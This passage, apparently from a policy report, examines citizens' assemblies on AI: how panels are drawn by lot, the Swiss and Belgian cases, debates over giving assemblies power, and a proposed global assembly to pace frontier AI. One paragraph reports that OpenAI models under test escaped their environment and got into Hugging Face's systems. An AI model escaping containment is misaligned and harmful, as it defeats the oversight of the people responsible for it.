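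Their own algorithm, LEXIMIN, assigns probabilities to a list of whole panels so that the volunteer least likely to be chosen has as high a chance as the quotas allow. It then does the same for the second-lowest chance, and so on up. Finally, it uses these probabilities to draw one panel at random.

For example, suppose five people volunteer for a panel of two, which must have one woman and one man, and one graduate and one non-graduate. Ana, Bea and Eve are women, and Carl and Dan are men. All except Eve and Carl are graduates. Only three pairs meet the quotas: Ana with Carl, Bea with Carl, and Eve with Dan. If each pair is equally likely to be chosen, Carl has a two-in-three chance of a place because he is the only man without a degree, and everyone else has a one-in-three chance. Lowering Carl's chance would push Ana's or Bea's below one in three.

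Hundreds of volunteers can form far too many valid panels to list, so the program starts with a few and keeps adding whichever panel would improve fairness most, until no addition would help. In the pool of 1,727, this raised the lowest chance of selection to 2.6%. By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assemblies, had used LEXIMIN for more than 40 panels. Brett Hennig of the foundation co-wrote the article. An audience cannot easily check a computer's draw, so Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia (2021) then studied how organisers could make the final choice by a plain lottery that people can watch, with equal odds for each panel.

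All this makes the draw fairer among volunteers but does nothing for people who ignored the letter. *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a post on the sortition blog Equality by Lot, remarked that quotas only "supposedly" make up for an unrepresentative pool, and the doubt is justified. In the worked example, 42 is the right number of non-graduates, but all of them answered a letter about AI. If people who are confident, worried or free at weekends answer more often, every group in the pool will contain too many of them. Organisers cannot correct this with a quota if they did not ask about the trait or do not know how common it is in the population.

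In the Swiss assembly, quotas reduced the over-representation of graduates but did little to raise the share of people on the political right. Of 7,000 people invited, 734 completed a questionnaire and 177 of those (2.5% of the people invited) offered to attend. Graduates were 44% of respondents and 49% of volunteers, but the weighted draw brought them down to 37.5% of the assembly. People who placed themselves clearly on the political right fell from 11% of respondents to 7% of volunteers, and made up only 8% of the assembly, or three members. The organisers also suspected that the technical subject had discouraged people who felt unfamiliar with AI from returning the questionnaire. Quotas also cannot bring in anyone outside the area where the letters were sent, which is one reason some people propose a global assembly.

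### What the assemblies on AI were asked, and what they answered

| Assembly | Convener | Members and time | Question, in short | Official response on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | EPFL AI Center, at a federal university, with the University of Geneva | 40 people, four days | What do citizens fear and expect from AI, and what should be done? | None in the final report |
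| Belgium, February to April 2024 | Belgian foreign ministry | 60 people, three weekends | How should AI develop in Europe, and what should come first in the next five years? | Feedback at a closing event |
| UK People's Panel on AI, autumn 2023 | Connected by Data, a non-profit organisation | About a dozen people, during one week of events | What should happen next with AI? | None in the convener's early list of mentions |
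| EU panel on democratic resilience | European Commission | About 150 people, three sessions over three months | How can the EU strengthen democratic life? | The Commission says the proposals will inform its work |
| Brussels climate assembly, from October 2026 | Brussels-Capital Region and its environment agency | About 65 people, several sessions | How can digital technology become sustainable and fair? | None yet; the recommendations are due in February 2027 |

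The Swiss assembly made 20 proposals, mostly about AI in daily life. Members wanted a label for work made by humans, stronger copyright, awareness courses, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also asked for a federal AI office and an independent body to audit good practice, either of which could in principle supervise frontier developers. But they did not propose tests for dangerous capabilities or conditions for releasing a new model, although 63% of the people who answered the earlier questionnaire were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable.

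The Swiss assembly's independence is open to question. The main expert speaker, Marcel Salathé, came from the centre that convened and partly funded the assembly, and one proposal asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL among the possible recipients. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and nothing in the report suggests that anyone steered them towards the request. Still, the members spent four days as EPFL's guests and may well have had it in mind when they discussed research funding. An outside convener would have removed this doubt.

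Two members of the Swiss parliament spoke to the assembly on its first day, but the final report mentions no promise by an authority to reply. The organisers call the results a "working basis" for discussion and, on the web page *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, a "compass" for policymakers and civil society.

Although the Belgian government convened its panel itself, which should have made a response easier to get, the timing was poor. EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, eleven weeks before the panel first met. The organisers also asked for a broad vision rather than recommendations, because they feared that technical proposals would soon be out of date. They deliberately left out how AI works. In their view, citizens bring social and human rather than technological expertise to such a panel.

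The members were nevertheless surprised to learn that the Act treats deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound) as low risk, and asked for a high-risk classification. In its press release, *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, the presidency acknowledged some distance between citizens' concerns and the content of the Act. Most of the panel's nine key messages dealt with AI in ordinary life, such as work, schools and medicine, but a few came closer to frontier AI. The panel warned that a handful of mostly non-European companies held too much power, citing OpenAI, and it wanted global agreements on AI. Its "avenues to explore" included letting the EU verify the data used to train models and giving Europe the power to force misused systems off its market. The panel did not discuss how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to hold it back.

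The most serious criticism of the panel comes from Petit and Oleart (2026), who attended all three weekends. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, they argue that it was "citizenwashing", meaning that an authority uses citizens' presence to make its existing policy look democratic. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from research, consulting and business, while trade unions and digital rights groups were absent. A moderator cut off a participant who raised Israel's military use of AI. The organisers also changed the speakers for the last weekend to "re-balance" the mood, after early sessions were more critical of AI than they had expected.

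The researchers could follow only the French-speaking groups, but their detailed observations are strong evidence against the panel's independence. They are weaker evidence that steering shaped its recommendations. Petit and Oleart conclude that the panel largely endorsed existing EU policy on investment and competitiveness, and that calls for private investment and low taxes dominated its economic ideas. Yet in its report the panel also suggested a robot tax and a universal basic income, called monopolies unsustainable and contradicted the AI Act on deepfakes. People can also favour investment in European AI without being steered, and Petit and Oleart accept that agreement with official policy is not a fault in itself.

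In the organisers' questionnaires, members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5 over the three weekends, and their worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. The organisers took this as confirmation that such panels transform people's attitudes, but it might equally reflect who was invited to speak. Testing this would require a second group, also chosen by lot, that heard different speakers.

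The official response came at a closing event on 25 May 2024, where the Belgian government, EU institutions, companies and civil society gave feedback. AGE Platform Europe's *AGE joined citizen debate on artificial intelligence at the BEEU final event* quotes Dubravka Šuica, then a vice-president of the European Commission, as saying "we should ensure we leave no one behind". Her statement repeated one of the panel's main demands almost word for word but committed the Commission to nothing. Neither the panel's report nor the critics' study contains a point-by-point reply to the nine messages, so the panel falls short on answerability as well as uptake.

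The UK People's Panel was the closest in time to a political event on frontier AI, the AI safety summit that the British government hosted in November 2023. Ministers and company executives discussed frontier models at the summit. The panel instead attended the AI Fringe, a separate programme of events whose organisers wanted to widen the conversation beyond frontier safety. Its members called for, among other things, an international body to govern AI and a continuing conversation with the public. Two weeks after the summit, Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023) reported one new reference to the panel, in a charity's account of an event on AI and climate change, and asked readers to send in others. That was very early to look for influence, but Connected by Data had every reason to publicise a government response if it had received one.

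AI has been only part of the agenda at more recent public panels. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that the EU panel on democratic resilience submitted 23 recommendations, which address technology mainly through reliable information, safer online spaces and media literacy. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said they "reinforce our commitment" to democratic trust, which suggests support for existing work more than a change of course. Hannaert (2026), in *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*, reports that the Brussels climate assembly is considering dependence on technology companies and the use of AI, along with the environmental impact of digital equipment. A regional government can decide how its offices buy and use AI, but it has little say over how a developer trains or tests a frontier model.

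The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* announces a 2026 report with recommendations for the Scottish and UK governments. The report is based on a one-day stakeholder assembly of 99 people from government, the health service, finance, academia, civic groups and the wider public. The university does not say that participants were chosen by lot, so the case does not belong on this list. The report's main recommendation to the UK government is a standing citizens' assembly on AI. This reflects the views of a well-informed group of mostly professional participants, and randomly chosen residents might recommend something different.

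A British example from healthcare was more closely connected to rule-making. In June, the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), published findings from a programme that included public deliberative sessions run by the Health Foundation, a charity. The findings went to a commission that had not yet written its recommendations on regulating AI in healthcare, and its chair said they would directly influence the result. The public could therefore reach the people drafting the proposals before those proposals were final. The Belgian panel had neither advantage with the AI Act. However, the British rules concerned medical uses of AI, not frontier models as such.

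### Counting what changed

Suppose an assembly makes 60 recommendations and the government adopts 10 within two years. A minister announces that one in six has become policy. A researcher then checks the bills, budgets and ministry plans from before the assembly's first meeting and finds 7 of the 10 already there. Excluding those 7, uptake is 3 of 60, or 5%, rather than 17%.

The figure of 3 is provisional. As with the invented Model Safety Office, the researcher still has to check whether anyone else asked for those changes first and whether any of the 7 existing plans had been in doubt.

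The wording of the recommendations also affects how many count as adopted. Almost any government can claim to have adopted "invest in education about AI". The Swiss proposal for a new federal office is much easier to check, because people can see whether the office exists. The Belgian organisers asked their panel for a vision, which made the uptake of its recommendations nearly impossible to measure.

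Counting how often a policy cites a citizens' panel is a poor way to judge whether the panel influenced it. In 2023 the European Commission convened 150 citizens to discuss virtual worlds (simulated online environments), and it published its strategy on the subject three months after the last session. Petit and Oleart found that the strategy acknowledged the panel but mostly kept its input separate, bringing in recommendations at specific points or to support the Commission's own arguments. Someone who counted mentions would still conclude that the panel had succeeded. To tell whether the Commission adopted the panel's ideas, one would need an earlier draft of the strategy and a list of what changed.

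France's Citizens' Convention for Climate is a useful comparison because its members had many more advantages than anyone on the AI panels. From October 2019, 150 people chosen by lot worked for about nine months on how to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. Lawyers helped them draft legal text. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly by regulation.

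They made 149 proposals. Macron rejected three straight away, including a lower speed limit on motorways, and ministers and legislators weakened many others before the climate law passed in 2021. When the members met again in February 2021, they gave the government's treatment of their work an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. The French news site Reporterre counted about a tenth of the proposals as adopted unchanged. Ministers claimed far more because they included proposals that were partly adopted.

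Both sides were counting adopted measures, but even an adopted measure may owe little to the citizens. The convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the trip in under four hours. The 2021 law banned them where the train takes under two and a half. But the government had already made a two-and-a-half-hour limit a condition of its rescue of Air France in spring 2020, before the convention's final vote. The convention can therefore claim credit, at most, for extending that limit to other airlines.

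Assemblies have had clearer effects elsewhere. Flanigan and colleagues cite two in Ireland that led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion. In both cases the government put a yes-or-no constitutional question to a referendum. A government that receives 149 separate proposals, by contrast, can choose the ones it likes.

*Cherry-Picking Participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018) followed several hundred proposals from local participatory processes in Spain and found that authorities were more likely to adopt those that cost little and did not challenge existing policy. Many of these processes were not assemblies chosen by lot, so their adoption rates do not carry over to AI, though the pattern probably does. Both the Swiss and the Belgian members asked for public awareness campaigns, which are fairly cheap and uncontroversial. Both also made proposals that would cost AI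 companies money or restrict what they do, such as the Swiss levy and the Belgian idea of opening training data to inspection. A government that ran the campaigns and ignored the rest could report a respectable number of adopted proposals without changing anything for AI developers. Researchers can guard against this by grading each recommendation for its cost and its challenge to current policy before learning which ones the government adopted.

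## Whether a citizens' assembly should decide, and whether one could do so globally

An authority that may pick among an assembly's recommendations has an incentive to pick the ones that demand the least of it. One remedy is to let the assembly decide. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, has argued for this in general and has since called for a global assembly on AI. Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, thinks that letting an assembly decide would violate the ideal of self-government that assemblies are supposed to serve.

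### Rule by lot, and the charge of blind deference

In *Open Democracy* (2020), Landemore argues that even fair elections leave most people with no realistic chance of office, because candidates need money, contacts, confidence and a willingness to campaign. A lottery gives everyone the same chance. Her system centres on the "open mini-public", a group of about 150 to 1,000 people chosen by lot, who meet for between a few days and a few years and have real power over the agenda and the law. Everyone else can send the members proposals and criticism online.

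She also expects such a body to decide well. Drawing on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, she argues that a group of people who think differently can solve hard problems better than a group of individually abler people who all get stuck at the same point. Critics have disputed how far Hong and Page's mathematical result applies to politics. Even if it does, it helps most with questions that everyday experience bears on, and it gives little reason to expect 60 residents to find the flaw in a test for cyberattack skills.

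Iceland was Landemore's main case. In 2010, 950 people chosen mostly at random met for a day to name the values that a new constitution should express. Voters then elected a council of 25 people from outside professional politics, which drafted the text and took comments online as it went. In a 2012 referendum, two-thirds of voters supported using the draft as the basis of a new constitution, but parliament never adopted it. For those who think citizens should have power, the lesson is that citizens cannot rely on politicians to enact their proposals. Landemore has since written *Politics Without Politicians* (2026). Nwanevu (2026) reviewed it in *Can We Save Democracy?* as a case for an alternative system of popular government.

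In *Democracy Without Shortcuts*, Lafont argues that people govern themselves only if they can see the laws they obey as ones they could reasonably endorse, and can challenge those they cannot. In her view, people defer blindly when they must obey decisions made by others they have no control over, with no good reason to think they would have decided the same way themselves. Delegation need not be blind, because a voter who leaves tax policy to her representative can vote him out at the next election.

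Her best argument is that two of the reasons supporters give for assemblies conflict. They recommend assemblies because the members resemble the public and because the members learn and change their minds, but the more the members change their minds, the less they resemble the public. The Belgian panel's members, for example, trusted AI much more by the last weekend than at the start, so the members who wrote the final report were probably no longer typical of those who hadn't taken part.

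Suppose that 60 of an assembly's 100 members want a pause in AI development when they arrive, the same share as in the population, and only 35 still want it when they leave. If the assembly has the final say, there will be no pause. A citizen who wants one must then obey an assembly whose majority agreed with her when it first met. She can't tell whether hearing the evidence would have changed her mind too, since 25 of the members who wanted a pause changed theirs and 35 did not.

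Landemore's strongest reply is that all representation involves deference, and that the problem is worse in elections than Lafont admits. Few voters know what their representative did on a committee last month, and the alternatives on the ballot may be no better. An assembly can publish its evidence and reasons, take submissions from anyone, and work under a mandate that voters approved. If voters can also overturn its decisions in a referendum, their deference is hardly blind.

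Lafont, who returned to the subject with Nadia Urbinati in *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024), could answer that publishing reasons does not give outsiders control. Assembly members go home afterwards, and nobody can vote them out. The promise that everyone may get a turn is also weak. If a country of 50 million adults seats a new assembly of 500 people every year, about 25,000 people will serve over 50 years, or one in 2,000. For a yearly assembly of 1,000 drawn from the world's roughly six billion adults, the figure over the same period is one in 120,000.

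Lafont is right about an assembly whose decisions cannot be appealed. But Landemore's reply is persuasive as a comparison with how frontier AI is governed now. The public already defers to engineers and executives who set danger thresholds inside a company, with no vote and often no access to the reasons. An open assembly would be better than that, but it should not necessarily have the final say, because the same complaint against the companies would also justify giving the power to a legislature.

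### Powers short of a final decision

*NPR / Planet Money Coverage of Sortition & Citizens' Assembly in Connecticut*, a post on the blog Equality by Lot, quotes a writer who lists three functions that supporters of sortition have suggested for a body chosen by lot: making the final decision, checking capture by elites, and generating information for the public. Lafont's objection applies directly only to making the final decision. She supports other uses of assemblies. Campaigners may cite an assembly's conclusions against a government that ignores them, or against a complacent majority. She would also convene assemblies early, on questions most people have not yet formed a view about, and many questions about frontier AI are like this.

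An assembly can inform voters and leave the decision to them. In Oregon, panels of about two dozen voters have studied ballot measures and written a page of findings for the pamphlet that the state sends to voters, who are free to ignore the findings. A state could use the same arrangement when its citizens vote on an AI measure drafted by a company or a campaign group.

Control over the agenda is a more substantial power, and it answers Young's complaint about panels that may discuss only what officials have left open. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a standing council of 24 citizens chosen by lot has picked the topics for separate citizens' assemblies since 2019. Parliament must debate the recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any. Nobody has to obey the council, but politicians cannot prevent a subject from being discussed by not asking about it. Some supporters of sortition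 think even this takes too much from the wider public. In *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy*, Kai (2025) turns to juries to address the weaknesses of both methods. One reader commented that proposals should need a minimum level of support, citing Robert Dahl's principle that the people as a whole must control the agenda.

An assembly can also send its proposal to a public vote, as British Columbia's did on electoral reform. In 2005, 57.7% of voters backed the proposal, but it failed because the government required 60%. This arrangement fits Lafont's view best, since everyone gets to hear the case and decide. It works less well for frontier AI, because voters can decide whether a state should license frontier models but cannot return to the polls whenever a new testing method makes last year's threshold obsolete.

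*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a narrower kind of decision for the United States. A council of 100 people chosen by lot would train for three months and then serve for two years. It would select three "model constitutions", documents that set out the values and instructions that should guide a model's behaviour. Candidates could come from developers, research organisations, or members of the public who gather 100,000 signatures. A developer could ignore the council's choices, but it would then lose federal contracts that required one of the three.

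Unlike most assemblies, Frazier's council would have leverage, and it would choose from finished texts instead of writing one under time pressure. However, experts from government and industry would compile the training materials, and developers would supply some of the candidate texts. Members might have to choose between documents that all leave the same matter to the company. The public's right to submit a text would protect against this if somebody had the money to write a good one and collect the signatures.

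### Which jobs suit an assembly

People often argue about how much power an assembly should have without asking what it would use the power for. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) separates four tasks: setting values and acceptable risk, diagnosing a technical incident, responding to an emergency, and reviewing whether institutions acted legitimately.

An assembly is best suited to setting values and acceptable risk. No one is an expert on how much danger other people should bear for the sake of better medicines or cheaper software, and the question can wait for several weekends of discussion. The answer must be specific to be useful. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, has long treated a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as the most that an industry should normally impose on a member of the public. An assembly might decide that the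 frontier models released in a year should together carry no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If regulators expected ten releases, they could allow each a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

Nobody can yet measure such a small probability for a frontier model, so specialists would have to turn the ceiling into tests and safeguards. That work can raise new questions of value, which an assembly cannot answer if it dissolves after its last meeting. This is a good argument for a standing body whose members rotate.

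A citizens' assembly is poorly suited to diagnosing an incident. When OpenAI models being tested broke out of their environment in the summer of 2026 and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigators had to find out how the models had escaped and whether they could still do damage. Xiyue argues that specialists should do such work because it is urgent, requires knowledge that residents lack, and may involve details that are dangerous to share. Residents may still be able to follow an explanation afterwards.

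Emergencies pose a harder problem, because officials must act before anyone can deliberate and are most tempted to exceed their authority. Xiyue's solution is for an assembly to help set the limits in advance, when members have time to debate them. It might propose that officials may take a model offline for up to 72 hours on credible evidence of danger, must publish their reasons within two weeks, and need a vote in the legislature for any extension. These limits would bind officials only if legislators enacted them. Because a real emergency might not resemble any that the assembly had imagined, it would be sensible to limit how long the powers last and what they cover instead of listing the events that may trigger them.

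An assembly also has an advantage in reviewing officials' conduct afterwards, which resembles the work of a jury, because its members have no department to defend. California has a similar body at local level. Each county seats a civil grand jury every year, usually of 19 residents, which investigates local government and publishes its findings. The officials concerned must answer each recommendation and explain any refusal. A similar body for frontier AI would need the right to see documents, including confidential ones, so that it didn't have to rely on officials' own accounts. It should also have new members, because people who helped to set the limits would be poorly placed to notice faults in them.

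An assembly can therefore contribute to three of Xiyue's four tasks, and it does not need the final say on any of them. It can recommend a risk ceiling or emergency limits to legislators, and a critical review works by obliging officials to answer. This division of labour eases much of the dispute between Landemore and Lafont, at least within a country, but it assumes that there is a legislature to receive the recommendation.

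### Everyone affected

Frontier AI affects people far beyond any one legislature's territory. According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Dahl called a version of this perhaps the best general principle of inclusion available, and Habermas's "everyone it might affect" is similar. According to the rival all-subjected principle, only people who must obey a rule should have a say in it. The two principles lead to very different results for SB 53, because only a few companies must obey it, while an engineered disease could kill people in Lagos or Lima.

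The philosopher Robert Goodin showed in 2007 that the all-affected principle is more demanding than it looks. It gives a say to everyone a decision will affect, but nobody can list those people until the decision has been made. Goodin therefore proposed including everyone who could possibly be affected by any option that might come up. For most local decisions, that sounds absurd. It would give a Peruvian farmer a say over a car park in Sacramento, because the money might have gone to foreign aid instead.

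AI strains the principle because the absurd-sounding answer may be correct here. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, everyone alive has a stake in its release, and so do people not yet born, who cannot take part in an assembly. Their stakes are also unequal. A translator whose income depends on what the next model can do has more at risk from some decisions than a retired judge. Some theorists would give people influence in proportion to their stakes, but nobody has a reliable way to work out those proportions for a technology whose effects are disputed.

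DemocracyNext's *AI governance* points out that AI affects everyone, but not everyone can take part in every decision. The organisation, which promotes citizens' assemblies, therefore favours choosing participants by lot and rotating them. Choosing by lot makes a global process feasible, but an assembly that matched the world's population would not reflect who holds power over AI. Of 100 members, about 17 would live in China and four in the United States, whereas China has roughly 15% of global AI computing capacity and the United States 75%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). The US government is unlikely to let an assembly with so few Americans decide what American companies must do.

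The principle does not strictly require that, because the "say" it supports can mean either a vote or just a hearing and a reasoned reply. On the weaker reading, the principle is a strong argument for consulting people worldwide about frontier AI, but a much weaker one for letting a global body overrule national legislatures.

### Two races and a stag hunt

*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) had already called for a global assembly on AI alongside local ones. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reported that organisers were setting up a permanent global assembly, which would start with climate. The most ambitious version followed in September 2026, eleven days after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to improve their models more slowly.

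Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argue that the companies cannot slow down just by agreeing to. American developers are racing each other within a larger race between the United States and China. Companies and officials use the race with China to justify the domestic one, since the standard argument in Washington against binding regulation is that China would win. According to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), Amodei himself thinks that developers in democracies can slow down only as far as America's lead over China allows. A six-month lead would allow at most six months of delay.

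Landemore and Tang think such a race is closer to a stag hunt, a game named after a story of Rousseau's, than to a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them hold their positions. Any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter goes after a hare only if he expects the others to give up. Many people think of the race as a prisoner's dilemma instead, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does.

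The table gives invented payoffs for the outer race. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the United States, and the second is its value to China.

| | China paces itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States paces itself** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each government does best to do what it expects the other to do. Pacing itself yields 4 rather than 3 if the other also paces itself, and racing yields 2 rather than 0 if the other races. Both pacing and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on how much the governments trust each other. Let *p* be the probability the United States assigns to China pacing itself. For the United States, pacing is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so pacing is the better choice only when *p* is above two-thirds.

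Verification lowers that bar. If inspectors would catch a cheat early, a country that had been pacing itself could start racing again before it fell far behind. Suppose this raises the payoff for pacing while the other side races from 0 to 1. Pacing is then worth 1 + 3*p*, and Washington needs to think cooperation only a little more likely than not. In a stag hunt, players fail to cooperate because they fear being the only one to do so, so easing that fear can change what they do without threats.

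More players make trust harder to sustain. Suppose six American developers face the same payoffs, and a single defector is enough to spoil the slowdown. If a company thinks each of its five rivals has an independent 90% chance of keeping its word, it should put the chance that all five will at only 59%. That is below two-thirds, so the company races.

All of this depends on the 3 in the table, the value of racing while the other side holds back. If that value were 5, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Racing would beat pacing whatever the rival did, and certainty that the rival would hold back would only make racing more attractive. Landemore and Tang assume that a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. President Trump has said the reverse, that "whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans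 Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). If he means it, the United States is playing a different game from the one in the table, and an assembly that vouched for China's restraint would not slow the United States down.

Amodei's rivals quickly supported him, which is some evidence that the companies are in a stag hunt. The evidence is weak, because a company can endorse a slowdown without giving anything up until one of them has to go first. The signs are worse between the governments. Eunews reports that a White House adviser told the developers they were free to slow down on their own, while China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering and "vicious competition".

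### Can a witness without power supply assurance?

Landemore and Tang say that assurance requires verification and a witness whom every party believes. They see Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees as the start of verification. But evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds will not reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. According to the Korea Times, nine of twelve leading companies have set thresholds at which a model calls for extra caution, but these thresholds differ and have no common benchmark. Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both developers and national governments.

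They reject coercion and do not want a single world power in charge of frontier AI, so their assembly would observe and set the pace of development but have no police force to enforce it. It would need at least the power to define what counts as keeping pace, to appoint or approve inspectors, and to publish the inspectors' findings without anyone's permission. Residents cannot tell from a conference room whether a data centre is secretly training a larger model, so they would depend on the inspectors, who would need governments to let them in.

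They would also depend on some tools that do not yet exist. The Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties* compares the problem with nuclear arms control, in which adversaries could agree on limits only after engineers had built ways to count warheads and to distinguish a weapon from a power plant. Engineers still have to do the same work for AI before the United States and China could trust each other's promises. An assembly convened before then would have little evidence of whether those promises were being kept.

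Once the tools existed, cooperation in a true stag hunt could survive without enforcement. A public finding that everyone is keeping to the agreed pace would give each side the confidence to continue, and if the finding was that someone had cheated, the others could respond. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to make cheating less profitable. In the version of the table with the 5, a penalty of 2 for racing alone would reduce the 5 to 3 and restore the stag hunt. An assembly could impose such a penalty only through public anger. In the five national polls that Hendrix compares, between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, so an assembly would find a receptive audience in the United States. China's leaders, however, face no competitive national election. If an assembly's verdict put pressure on only one side, it would worsen the fear of being left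 behind that Landemore and Tang want to relieve.

They make a good case for independent inspectors and common thresholds, but it is less clear why the witness should be a group of citizens. An international agency staffed by specialists could also be independent of the developers. Citizens could add a legitimate choice of how much risk is acceptable, which is the task that suits assemblies best.

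Selecting and funding a global assembly would immediately test its promised independence. The 2021 global assembly on climate used a lottery weighted by population to pick 100 places around the world, where local groups recruited the members. With the same method, about a sixth of the seats would go to people in China, so the assembly would need the Chinese government's tolerance. Members from any authoritarian country might also have reason to fear how their government would react to their votes, and the US government could raise that objection as soon as it disliked a finding.

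Funding is just as awkward. France's national climate convention cost more than €5 million, even without intercontinental travel or interpreters for dozens of languages. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published a month before her essay with Tang, Landemore addressed the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta by name and asked developers to put resources into a worldwide process. She also asked governments for public funding and official standing. But the later assembly is supposed to be independent of both developers and governments. Donors could reduce this problem by paying several years in advance into a pooled fund, with a cap on each donor's share and no say over the questions or speakers, though developers could still decline to renew.

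The August plan has three tiers. In the first, AI systems would question hundreds of millions of people through the developers' platforms and produce, within months, a draft statement of what people want from AI and what it should never do. Participants in live online discussions would then test and correct the draft. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft. Landemore concedes that the fast first tier would have limited legitimacy, and she wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that the companies do not control the process.

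The result would have no more legal force than the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments violate daily but campaigners have cited for decades to some effect. Landemore adds that countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and to favourable terms for chips and computing. Other governments would have to impose those penalties, so the plan would still depend on enforcement. The threat would also do little to sway the country that has three-quarters of the computing capacity.

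### What the UN offered, and what campaigners want from it

The United Nations already has a forum that might accommodate a global assembly. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 researchers and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) recounts that all 193 member states were invited to the Dialogue's first session in Geneva in July 2026, a few weeks after the G7 seated AI executives with heads of government at Évian. According to Finlay's *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), the panel assesses the evidence, and participants in the Dialogue are meant to use it to guide policymakers.

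Finlay, who co-led the session on safe and trustworthy AI, described a gathering of governments, scientists and civil society organisations. These groups could speak for citizens in Geneva, but she mentioned no role for an assembly chosen by lot. At the end of July, campaigners were still publishing practical steps the next Dialogue could take to support a citizens' track, so the first had probably not set one up.

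Those campaigners belong to the Citizens' Track on AI, whose interim secretariat is Connected by Data. The campaign lists some 30 supporting organisations from several continents, none of them a frontier developer. It wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to be central to international AI governance, and local decisions about AI to draw on everyone they affect. In September 2026 it held workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for community assemblies. Starting locally is cheaper than flying 100 people to Geneva and can reach many more, but organisers will have to combine the results of assemblies that heard different evidence and answered different questions.

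Connected by Data had set out a wider range of options in its 2024 paper *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*. Citizens could review the reports and agendas of AI summits, or meet in an independent global assembly. Organisers could run a series of dialogues in many countries, or use technology to collect and combine the views of many more people. They could also add questions about AI to assemblies on other subjects, as Brussels has since done with its climate assembly. A review of summit reports would probably increase uptake the most at the least cost, because citizens would be responding to a document that officials are already discussing. An independent assembly would have more control over its agenda but would have to secure its own access to the people in power.

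Even a full citizens' track at the UN would lead only to a forum that makes no binding rules and whose two most important members disagree about its purpose. Other countries may offer a more promising route to a formal rule. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr's suggestion that states such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with EU members, make access to their combined markets conditional on safety tests before release and independent audits. They want these countries to agree on an agenda before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. If these governments asked a joint citizens' assembly how much risk their populations would accept, they could write its answer into the conditions for selling a model in their countries. A developer in California would then have to meet those conditions or stop selling there.

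## How legislatures take in citizens' views on frontier AI

Citizens can seek a binding rule on frontier AI through the legislators they elect, without waiting to be invited to an assembly. But many other people work on a bill after a voter has spoken to her representative, and companies can afford to follow it through every stage.

### The route of a bill

California's procedure matters most for frontier AI, since many of the large developers are headquartered there. A legislator, called the author, introduces the bill, but an outside organisation, called the sponsor, often drafts it and finds the author. (Elsewhere "sponsor" usually means the legislator.) A union or a youth group can therefore write the first version of a statute if it has someone who can draft law.

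| Stage | What happens | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | The author submits a text | Civil society groups and companies supply wording; a resident can suggest an idea |
| Policy committee | Members hear witnesses, amend the bill and vote; staff publish an analysis that lists supporters and opponents | Anyone can send a letter or state a position in the room |
| Fiscal committee | Members weigh the cost and settle hundreds of bills in one sitting | Mostly lobbyists, officials and the author's staff, who negotiate beforehand |
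| Votes in both chambers | Each chamber must pass the same text, which has to be public for 72 hours before the final vote | Constituents call their members; organised groups count votes |
| Governor | Signs, vetoes, or lets the bill become law without a signature | Letters, press campaigns, private meetings |

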